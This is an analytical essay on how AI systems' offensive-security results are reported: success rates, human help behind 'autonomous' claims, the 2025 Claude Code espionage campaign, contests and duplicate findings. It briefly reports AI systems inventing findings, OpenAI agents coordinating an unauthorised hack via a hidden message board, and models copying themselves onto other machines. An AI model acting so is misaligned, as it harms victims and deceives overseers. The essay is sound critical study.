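Suppose a system succeeds on 2% of targets, and its results on different targets are independent. If it tries 50 targets, the chance that it fails on all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of at least one success. If it tries 500, it will succeed about 10 times on average, and usually between 4 and 16 times. A vendor could then publish a list of 10 real vulnerabilities.

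The same list could come from a far better or far worse system. The table assumes that each attempt costs $20.

| Targets tried | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% | $40 |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1% to 3.7% | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% | $20,000 |

A reader needs the first column to calculate the success rate, its margin of error and the price. The ten successes alone show only that the rate is above zero.

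Anthropic published one result of this kind. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in about a thousand open-source repositories. The model gained full control of what the program did next on ten targets, or about one in 700 runs. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the same number of runs and never gained full control. This result attracted less attention than the OpenBSD story, but it is much better evidence of how often the model succeeds and how it compares with other models. If these runs cost as much as those on OpenBSD, just under $20 each, one takeover would cost about $14,000.

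The OpenBSD campaign itself allows only a rough estimate of the cost per finding. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 each. That excludes the cost of checking the findings.

Semgrep's test shows that none of the five models reliably found the two flaws without very revealing hints. Its headline conclusion, that none of them could find the flaws without such hints, is a much stronger claim than eight runs can support. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of its runs will miss it in eight straight runs about two times in three, and zero successes in eight runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

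### Heelan's hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) reported failures as carefully as successes. While examining ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, he had manually found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. He used this flaw to test o3, then OpenAI's new reasoning model.

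Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, covering the login request handler and the functions it calls. He explained what ksmbd does, asked the model to look for use-after-free flaws, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could only read the code. He sent the same prompt 100 times.

OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in eight runs and concluded in 66 that there was none. It also produced 28 false reports. (The figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) It therefore succeeded in about 8% of runs, and 8 of its 36 reports, or 22%, were correct by Heelan's own judgement. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs out of 100 and Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan called o3's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide about one time in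 five.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw. In the other reports, he found a similar flaw in the logoff code that he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. He put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about one to 50.

The headline "AI finds a zero-day in the Linux kernel" would have been true, but it would have omitted Heelan's disclosure that an expert had picked the code, named the type of flaw and read through dozens of wrong reports. Heelan also published his prompts and admitted that he had no evidence they helped. His main omission is the number of runs that reported the new flaw.

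*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of a 2026 talk by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes a short script that pointed Opus 4.6 at every file in the kernel in turn. It traces five confirmed vulnerabilities to this work, two of them in ksmbd. Two older models, released roughly four and six months before Opus 4.6, could find only a small fraction of what it did.

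Small models have improved too. In *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes*, a modified open model with 27 billion parameters searched ksmbd alongside a verifier for a couple of days and found two more flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network. OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex found the same flaws much faster. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports around 200 distinct kernel crashes found with the help of language models, more than 20 of which have CVE numbers. By November 2026 OpenAI was claiming that its cyber model had found nearly 1,000 kernel issues.

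These totals show that models have improved greatly since o3, but they aren't success rates and can't be compared with Heelan's eight in 100. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) does give a success rate, as its agents reproduced more than half of 100 known, exploitable kernel flaws. But reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one, because somebody has already found the right place in the code.

Heelan reported on newer models in the same style in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that wrote exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Each agent had ten runs, with a standard limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 for Opus 4.5. Together they produced over 40 distinct exploits in six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. The run that solved the hardest scenario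 cost about $50, but Heelan put the true cost nearer $150 because he ran four agents in parallel.

### OpenAI's Codex Security launch

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the 2026 announcement of an agent that reviews code for vulnerabilities, contains many numbers but no success rate. The numbers come from scans for customers in a trial and separate scans of open-source projects.

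| Count | Customers' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanned | over 1.2 million commits in 30 days | not published |
| Repositories or projects scanned | not published | not published; seven named as receiving reports |
| Runs and their cost | not published | not published |
| Candidate findings | 792 critical, 10,561 high | not published |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | not published | 14 CVEs |
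| Rejected reports | not published | not published |

OpenAI reported scanning 1.2 million commits in customers' code but did not say how many of the findings proved real. It also reported 14 CVEs for confirmed flaws in open-source projects, without saying how much code it had scanned to find them. Dividing the CVEs by the commits would not give a meaningful rate, because the flaws came from different code.

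OpenAI noted that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits (saved changes to a program) and took this as a sign of little noise. But the percentage would be the same if all 792 critical findings were false. The agent reported about one critical or high-severity finding for every 106 commits.

OpenAI also reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than half across all repositories. That could mean a fall from 80% to just under 40%, which reviewers would still find tiring, or from 10% to just under 5%, which would be excellent. Its reported 84% cut in noise came from "one case", presumably the best among an unstated number of repositories.

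The CVEs are the most solid part of the announcement because anyone can look them up. OpenAI counted 14, with "dual reporting" on two, though its appendix lists 16 numbers. Three are in GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections. Seven are numbered consecutively, from CVE-2025-35430 to CVE-2025-35436, which suggests a single project. The list therefore covers far fewer projects than entries.

The agent's previous launch, under the name Aardvark, did include a rate. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the agent found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of "golden" repositories. This figure measures recall on a test that OpenAI selected, and recall on unfamiliar software could be much lower.

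### Attackers select too

Vendors can reasonably reply that attackers don't scan a random sample of software either. They pick promising targets, run the model as often as they can afford, discard the failures and use what works. Heelan made the technical part of this argument in a comment under his 2025 post, saying that with a reliable way to check solutions, it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense. If so, the "highlight reel" that *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticizes is close to what an attacker would get.

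Selective reporting does not undermine a claim that a model can do something at least once. If a model has written one working exploit for a fully patched program, an attacker with the same model could obtain one too, even if 999 other runs failed.

A list of ten successes does not show how often a model succeeds, and an attacker's budget depends on that rate. At $20 an attempt, a gang that will accept any victim pays $1,000 per success if the model succeeds on 2% of targets and $20,000 if it succeeds on 0.1%. Many more criminals can afford $1,000 than $20,000.

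An attacker who needs one particular target has a harder problem. If each run has an independent 2% chance of success, 150 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. But some failures are not due to chance. In one part of the AISLE test, ten models made four passes each, and 11 of the 95 flaws were missed in all 40 passes. More runs of the same models would probably have found few of those 11, so this calculation can greatly overstate how much repeated runs help.

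The best of many runs is fair evidence of an AI's ability to find flaws and write exploits, but poor evidence of its ability to move undetected through a live network. Heelan's essay on exploit generation points out that an attacker can copy a program to a private machine and try to break it a thousand times unnoticed, but one wrong move inside a victim's network may alert the defenders and end the operation. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten private attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, while an intrusion that ends at the first mistake has only a 10% chance.

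Attackers may also choose targets that vendors never tried. Schneier and Lie expect models to do best on popular software that resembles their training data, and worse on medical devices or industrial control systems unless the attacker brings expertise. Heelan was almost certain that agents built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in under a week. Both could be right, since such devices are often unfamiliar to a model and badly secured. Bajaj and colleagues found flaws in device firmware and in drivers without public source code, which supports Heelan's view. Success on Linux or Firefox is weak evidence either way about how models would do on such devices.

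### Results that firms hold back

Published results can also make a model look weaker than it is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of these vulnerabilities and called the published results a lower bound. Carlini had also left several hundred kernel crashes unreported because he had not had time to check them and did not want to send maintainers "potential slop". Bajaj and colleagues are still disclosing most of their 200 findings.

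Other results may never become public. OpenAI could hardly publish flaws in its customers' code, even if all 792 critical findings were real. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of weaknesses that their models had found in widely used cryptography. A model's absence from public lists of discoveries is therefore poor evidence that it can't find such flaws.

The flaws that become public are not a random sample of those found, partly because some maintainers patch faster than others. Anthropic also sent its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 reports the reviewers had checked by the launch probably over-represent serious flaws.

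Unreported successes and unreported failures bias a success rate in opposite directions, and may not cancel out. Suppose a company reports ten successes in 100 attempts, a rate of 10%. If it had 60 successes in 3,000 attempts, the true rate is 2%. If it had 60 in 300, the true rate is 20%. Readers who see only the published figures can't tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low.

Safety is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts. Knowing that the search took a thousand runs doesn't help anyone attack OpenBSD. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a company can publish totals for a whole campaign, including failed runs and their cost, without revealing exploits or private prompts.

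Anthropic published hashes (short digital fingerprints) of documents describing some of the unpatched flaws it had found, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Once a document is released, readers can confirm that Anthropic had it at launch, but they can't tell how many runs had failed.

Heelan asked AI companies to state how many billions of tokens they had used to attack the Linux kernel and Firefox and how many exploits they had obtained, even if the answer was none. Finding no exploits would be informative if the search was large enough. For example, if 3,000 independent runs all failed, the success rate on those targets would be below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence.

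## Human involvement in results described as autonomous

Even when a company publishes every run, including failures, readers may not know how much of the work its system did, because "autonomous" has no fixed meaning in security marketing. It may mean that nobody intervened between starting the system and reading its report, or only that no human typed the commands.

### Where people enter

Suppose a company announces that its AI system took over a server through the colour-table overflow in Thumbline. People could have helped the system at six points.

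| Entry point | What a person might have done | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked Thumbline because it reads strangers' pictures | Whether AI could run a campaign alone |
| Building the tool | Connected the model to a debugger and a memory checker | How soon others could repeat the result |
| Steering a run | Told a stuck model to look at the colour table | Whether a novice could do it |
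| Completing an exploit | Turned the model's crash into a takeover | Whether a novice could do it |
| Discarding bad findings | Threw out nine reports that didn't reproduce | How much checking each success costs |
| Writing the report | Explained the flaw to the maintainer | The maintainer's workload, but not the danger from attackers |

If the concern is that AI will let novices break into computers, human help with steering and exploit completion matters most, because a novice can do neither. Help with building the tool matters less, since one person can build it and others can download it. An expert attacker can do all six jobs, so a result obtained with skilled help is still fair evidence of what an expert could achieve with AI, and the useful measure is the time saved. If the concern is an AI system that attacks with nobody directing it, every step that needs a person counts, including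 the choice of target.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests at the research organisation RAND. In the first, people had eight hours and could use the chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots gave no statistically significant benefit, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks, even among participants with some security background. In the second, the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

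The second round is strong evidence that these tasks no longer needed an expert to steer the agent. It is weaker evidence that novices could complete them, because they would still have to install the agent and notice when it hung. Also, no defender was watching the targets for an intruder.

### XBOW's rank on HackerOne

In June 2025, XBOW's system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as a fully autonomous penetration tester (a tool that attacks systems with their owners' permission) that "requires no human input". It also says that all findings were "fully automated", but that XBOW's security team reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

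Both statements can be true if "findings" refers only to the search. People had also helped to choose the targets. XBOW used language models and "some manual curation" to work out what each bounty programme allowed, and it still lost its place in one programme that banned automatic scanners. Its engineers then built software that scored websites on features such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages, and grouped near-identical sites to avoid duplicate work.

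The leaderboard ranked hackers by reputation, which rewards volume and therefore suits a system that can scan thousands of websites at once. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker earns the standard 7 points as soon as a company marks a report as triaged, meaning that it has accepted the report but not yet fixed the flaw. HackerOne takes the points back if the company later closes the report as anything other than resolved. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payment. Nine accepted reports without a bounty therefore earn 63 points, while one report with the largest bonus earns 57.

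*AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025) listed the outcomes of XBOW's reports that June. XBOW's own page now has slightly different figures.

| Outcome | Abdullahi, June 2025 | XBOW's page |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 132 | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 | 303 |
| New | not listed | 33 |
| Pending review | 125 | 125 |
| Duplicate | 208 | 208 |
| Informative | 209 | 209 |
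| Not applicable | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 1,013 | 1,044 |

In the June figures, companies had accepted 435 reports (132 resolved and 303 triaged). That is 43% of all the reports listed, or 49% excluding the 125 pending ones. In XBOW's current figures, the shares are 41% and 49%. If companies accepted every new and pending report, the share of all reports accepted would reach 57%.

The share of XBOW's reports that count as valid depends far more on how "valid" is defined than on the reports still pending. Companies had decided 886 of the reports on XBOW's page and had resolved only 15% of those. Counting triaged reports as valid too raises the share to 49%, and counting duplicates, most of which presumably described real flaws, raises it to 72%. Only 4% ended as "not applicable", the category for reports that show no valid issue. XBOW points out that many of the "informative" reports concerned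 flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as those in other companies' software. It would be wrong to say that half of XBOW's reports were false, or that all of them were confirmed.

XBOW came close to the second error. It wrote that programme owners had confirmed "every submission", but its own list includes 453 reports closed as duplicate, informative or not applicable and 158 still undecided. The list totals 1,044 reports, while the text gives "nearly 1,060". Elsewhere on the page, XBOW is described as reporting "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities. The share of findings that XBOW described as awaiting resolution, roughly 45%, does match the new, pending and triaged reports combined.

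XBOW reported that programme owners had given severity ratings to 885 of its submissions from the previous 90 days, rating 54 critical and 242 high. The 885 is not a count of new vulnerabilities, since it is twice the number of reports the owners had accepted. Even if all the accepted and undecided reports fell within those 90 days, at least 294 of the rated reports were marked duplicate, informative or not applicable.

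Most of the triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually pay nothing. Fewer bounty hunters are likely to compete for flaws that earn no money, so a rank based partly on such reports is weaker evidence that an AI can beat the best humans.

The effect of the human review on XBOW's rank is harder to judge. XBOW's staff withdrew most of the 36 "not applicable" reports themselves. A hunter loses no points for withdrawing a report but loses 5 if the company rejects it, so the withdrawals avoided a loss of at most 180 points, compared with the roughly 3,000 points that the accepted reports were worth at the standard rate. The review before submission could have avoided a much larger loss, but XBOW didn't publish how many findings its staff rejected at that stage.

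Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argued in *Cybersecurity AI* that XBOW's system was only semi-autonomous. He works for Alias Robotics, which makes the rival hacking framework CAI. He proposed a scale from 0 (no tools) to 5 (no human needed in any conditions) and placed both XBOW and CAI at levels 3 to 4, reasoning that a person who can veto a system's output is part of that system.

XBOW's system was not fully autonomous, but reviewers who can only reject reports don't help it find flaws. They only raise the share of the remaining reports that are correct. Unless XBOW's staff also repaired weak reports, the 433 accepted reports are good evidence that the software found flaws in live websites. An attacker could often skip this review, because a successful break-in already shows that the flaw is real.

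### How the review fell out of the story

XBOW disclosed the human review in the same sentence that claimed full automation. Abdullahi's article also mentioned the review, but below a headline and opening about an autonomous system that had outperformed human researchers. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins described XBOW's validators as a possible answer to false positives but did not mention the human reviewers, although Prins co-founded HackerOne, whose policy had required them.

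On 18 August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had reached first place globally for the second quarter, and concluded that AI could perform "at the highest level of security research". He did not mention the human review, although he had been quoted on it in June. In November, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* cited the rank as evidence of AI's progress. It also left out the reviewers, even though the article was about the hidden human work behind a different claim.

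The claim could mislead without any of these writers saying anything false, because a reader who saw it in November had no way to know that people had checked the reports. Prins did acknowledge another problem with the comparison, which was that a company with a paid team was not competing on the same terms as one person. HackerOne was therefore planning to separate individuals from companies on its leaderboards.

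### Capture-the-flag contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in each security puzzle, and a team scores by submitting it. Wrong answers score nothing, so nobody has to triage the results. But people still choose the puzzles, build the agents and decide when to step in.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Hack The Box ran one of the first public contests between AI agents and human teams in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one puzzle.

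The organisers had made the contest easy for AI teams to enter. They limited the puzzles to cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which an agent could tackle on its own machine. They also set the difficulty so that one of their earlier agents would solve about half.

Petrov and Volkov call the agents "fully autonomous". *CAI* (2025) describes the CAI team's own entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. The difference may be small, but "mostly" leaves open how often somebody intervened. According to Anthropic, the researcher in charge of its entry was moving house, started Claude 32 minutes late and went back to carrying boxes while Claude solved puzzles and submitted flags. Claude finished 30th and would have finished 22nd if it had started on time.

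Human work on the tool made little difference in that contest. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent, another entrant had spent 17 hours, and Palisade used an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a suitable prompt. All three solved 19 puzzles. A week later, some of the agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a broader contest in which about two-thirds of the puzzles required connecting to another machine. CAI solved 20 of 62 and came 859th of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's Claude Code setup, which its developers had not designed to make such connections, solved five. That low score reflects the missing connection and doesn't show that the model lacked skill.

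Contest ranks also depend on when they are checked. A later paper on CAI, also titled *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), reports that CAI ranked sixth overall during the first three hours, before the team paused it. CAI finished 20th. In another 2025 contest, run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

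Human help can slow a model down. In the high-school contest where Claude reached the top 3%, it progressed most slowly while a researcher copied puzzles into a chat window and discussed them with it. It did far better once it could use security tools directly. A result obtained through a chat window may therefore involve more human labour and still understate what the model can do.

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the use of this more manual method in three elite contests. Palisade's operators either pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a general request for a solution or used OpenAI's Codex. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message, and it corrected itself in one attempt. In the hardest of the contests, GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams. It solved one puzzle there in 35 minutes with two requests. The median human solver took almost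 six hours on that puzzle, and the fastest took 25 minutes.

A novice could have done most of what those operators did, so the result is good evidence that GPT-5 can help novices with puzzles of this kind. It is weak evidence that GPT-5 could run an attack unattended. Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI systems still needed human guidance to combine separate exploits into a full campaign.

AI systems have since won some contests. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an AI system won a four-hour university contest in November 2025 with 215 points, against 205 for the best human team. Only 22 teams solved anything. In 2026 an AI system from Veria Labs came first of 688 teams at BSidesSF, according to Shapira (2026) in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*. Sixteen teams tied on the maximum score, so the contest's ranking rules determined their order. The final of the international Codegate contest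 in July 2026 was a harder test. The first AI entrant came 18th in the general division, according to the Korean reporter 유 (2026) in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*.

By then, the human teams were often using AI too. According to the same Korean report, the choice and combination of AI models played a large part in deciding Codegate's winner. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 Hack The Box event had registered AI agents. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes a 2026 contest in which some entrants used agents against the rules, and the organisers disqualified some of them. An AI system that finishes ahead of 90% of "human" teams in such a field may have beaten many teams that used similar models, and lost to more skilled teams that also used them.

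Comparisons between AI-assisted and unassisted teams suggest that human skill still matters. In Hack The Box's November 2025 contest, AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the field, but at 1.7 times the rate among the top 5%. Some weaker AI-assisted teams were slower, and Shapira describes teams that lost time by following an agent into repetitive work. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the AI because teams chose whether to use it, so part of the 3.2-fold gap could come from other differences between the two groups.

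*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) used a better design. The researchers ran a 24-hour campus contest, recorded every exchange between the participants and their AI assistant, and gave the same new puzzles to agents working alone. Such records, which most contest results lack, can show whether a person supplied the key idea or only pasted in a file.

The Decoder reports that in Palisade's 2026 laboratory tests, the success rate of leading models at hacking another machine and starting a copy of a model there rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

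### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into "a handful". The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

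Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets. They also approved the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the final decision about which data to take. Two examples in the account give times:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
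| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Humans accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, but a much larger share of the decisions that could stop the attack, because Claude could not proceed without approval. A percentage of "work" therefore means little without its unit. Anthropic's estimate drew on request volumes, the pace of the operation and patterns of activity. Peaks of several operations per second rule out a person typing each command, but they don't show how much thought people had put into the software that sent the requests.

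The main human contribution was the framework around Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built it and that this was the hardest part of the system. Nobody outside the group knows how long it took. If it took 500 hours, as CAI did, that would equal 3,000 ten-minute approvals. A share that covers only "tactical" work excludes the time spent building the framework, and Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude.

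Klein also said that the operation was not fully automatic, and that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before the operation continued. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour run could, in principle, keep 24 runs going at once. The campaign is therefore important evidence that AI can help experts, but poor evidence that a novice could have done the same, since the group had the skill to build the framework and check its output.

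Claude's output needed checking because, according to Anthropic, the model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible, because a company trying only to make its model look formidable would have had little reason to include it.

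Critics objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out of its report. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces such as domain names and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. The Stack collected similar complaints, including one from a specialist who listed what such reports normally contain, such as the addresses used in the attack, the names of the tools and a standard classification of the techniques. Anthropic had published none of these. The security firm Volexity had shown that this was possible a month earlier, when it published such details in its own report on suspected AI use by a China-linked group. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

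Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly addresses the complaint, because those recipients could search their own networks, but the public still can't verify the campaign. Even a full list of indicators would mainly confirm the break-ins, and would reveal little about how much of the work the model had done. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for more relevant evidence, including how often people had to intervene, where the model had invented results, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Redacted session logs could show the first two without helping attackers much.

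This claim also changed as others repeated it. Although CyberScoop's article paid attention to the human labour involved, it opened by saying that Anthropic had described breaches of at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had actually described about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. The later entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, mentions the human operators who divided up the tasks and wrote the prompts, but it presumably relies on Anthropic's account and so shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

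The approvals that attackers used in 2025 are also a poor guide to what later systems need. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a mid-2026 case in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

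Another figure of about 80% circulated in 2025 with far less evidence behind it. That April, the cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

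The exact figure was 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024. Critics objected that the paper counted an attack as AI-driven if the group behind it was thought to use AI for anything, and did not explain how it had established that use. Under such a rule, a gang that used a chatbot to translate one ransom note and then carried out 300 attacks by hand would add 300 attacks to the total. None of the six entry points affects the count, because the rule does not consider what the AI did in each attack.

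As it spread, the claim grew from a loose association between gangs and AI tools into one about autonomous attacks. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks, and described criminals deploying agents that could run a ransomware campaign from scouting to extortion.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense and that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods. MIT Sloan then took the paper down and, according to Techzine, announced that it would release a revised version. The withdrawal leaves the 80% figure unsupported but doesn't establish a different one. Some ransomware groups probably used AI in those years, but estimating how many attacks depended on it would require evidence from the attacks themselves, such as the malware's code or a model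 provider's logs.

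## Duplicate findings, severity ratings and counts of published vulnerabilities

The 80% ransomware figure rested on a loose definition of an AI-driven attack. Totals of vulnerabilities found by AI likewise depend on what counts as one vulnerability, so two systems that each report 200 flaws may have found very different numbers of separate mistakes. The severity ratings and CVE numbers for those flaws also come from people with different interests in the result.

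### One flaw or several

Duplicates arise when one flaw crashes a program in several places, when a system finds a flaw that somebody already knows about, and when several teams running similar models report the same flaw. The crashes are the hardest to sort. In Thumbline, a picture with 300 colours might damage memory and crash the library only later, when it frees that memory. A picture with 50,000 colours might crash it immediately, during the copy. The same one-line check prevents both crashes. An unrelated mistake in how Thumbline reads captions could also damage memory and crash the library when it frees that memory.

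Automatic tools often compare stack traces, the lists of functions that were running at the moment of each crash. Comparing traces would count the colour-table overflow twice and might merge it with the caption mistake. Comparing code locations has similar problems, because one function can lack two separate checks, and a report may cite either the line with the mistake or the line that crashed. The most reliable method is to compare root causes and treat two reports as duplicates if one minimal fix would stop both crashes. It is also the slowest, because someone has to understand the flaw.

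*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured how much the rule for counting duplicates matters. Its researchers took 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled programs, and built 812 successive versions of the tool to find which change stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped nearly all of the crashes.

| Rule for telling bugs apart | Bugs counted |
|---|---|
| New path through the code | 57,044 |
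| Top three functions in the stack trace | 595 |
| Separate fix | 9 |

The stack-trace rule also grouped different bugs together. About 16% of its signatures matched more than one bug, and one of the nine bugs had no signature of its own, so the rule could have discarded it as a duplicate.

A poor rule for identifying duplicates can reverse a ranking. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer whose developers had used "unique crashes" to argue that it beat older tools. On three programs, MemLock produced far more unique crashes than the older fuzzer AFL, but it found three bugs and AFL found four.

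Language models can now do much of the work of matching reports that share a root cause. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had seven models search twelve Windows components without source code, and used GPT-6 Sol to judge the reports. In a test on 48 reports of ten known flaws, GPT-6 Sol grouped every report correctly, while comparing stack traces split the ten flaws into 20 groups.

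Even a good rule for removing duplicates gives different totals depending on whether researchers apply it within each model's reports or across all models. The seven models submitted 334 reports, of which 248 described unique flaws, 28 were valid duplicates and 58 failed. But a flaw counts as "unique" here if the same model had not already reported it, so a flaw that three models found counts three times. The estimated bounty value of $661,000 also includes these repeats, although a bounty programme would normally pay for each flaw only once. *MobileCybench* (2026) gives separate counts for its tests of mobile apps, in which 77 test configurations succeeded but reached only 19 distinct vulnerabilities.

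### What a duplicate shows

A duplicate of a report that is still secret is nearly as good evidence of skill as an original discovery. The model could not have read the earlier report, and an attacker running the same model that day could have found the same unpatched flaw. Duplicates also differ from false reports. In the Windows tests, the two models that found the most flaws, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, submitted 31 reports that added nothing new, of which 20 were valid repeats of their own findings. The other five models submitted 55 such reports, of which 47 failed validation.

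However, a duplicate gives defenders no new information and still takes up a maintainer's time. If the flaw was already public, the model may have seen the fix in training or looked it up during the run. XBOW's 208 duplicates are less likely to have been found this way if the earlier reports were still private, but other hunters found those flaws first.

Dates can help show whether a model discovered a bug or remembered its fix. Kim and colleagues cut the models off from the internet and compared the date of each later Windows fix with the model's training cutoff or release date. At most 27 of the 248 findings (11%) could reflect a fix the model had seen. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs, most of them unrelated to security, that maintainers had fixed over 18 months. That period included the known training cutoffs of the models they tested. A model that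 remembered fixes should have done better on bugs fixed early in the period, but the researchers detected no such advantage.

Duplicates also show how exclusive a discovery is. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the discussion of Bachmeyer's post on disclosure that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs were now reported more than once. The two figures measure different things, but a jump of that size would fit Bachmeyer's argument that a model will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions. Red Hat's Clemens Lang (2026) supported the argument by citing the duplicate reports that independent groups were sending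 during embargoes.

Bagnall added that the invalid reports so far seemed "all invalid in their own ways". If that were generally true, two matching reports would be good evidence of a real flaw. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes a counterexample. The maintainer of this colour-management library added a comment saying that a piece of correct code could overflow. Within days, people began reporting a "high importance vulnerability" there. Their tools had presumably all read the same comment, so the matching reports were not evidence of a real flaw.

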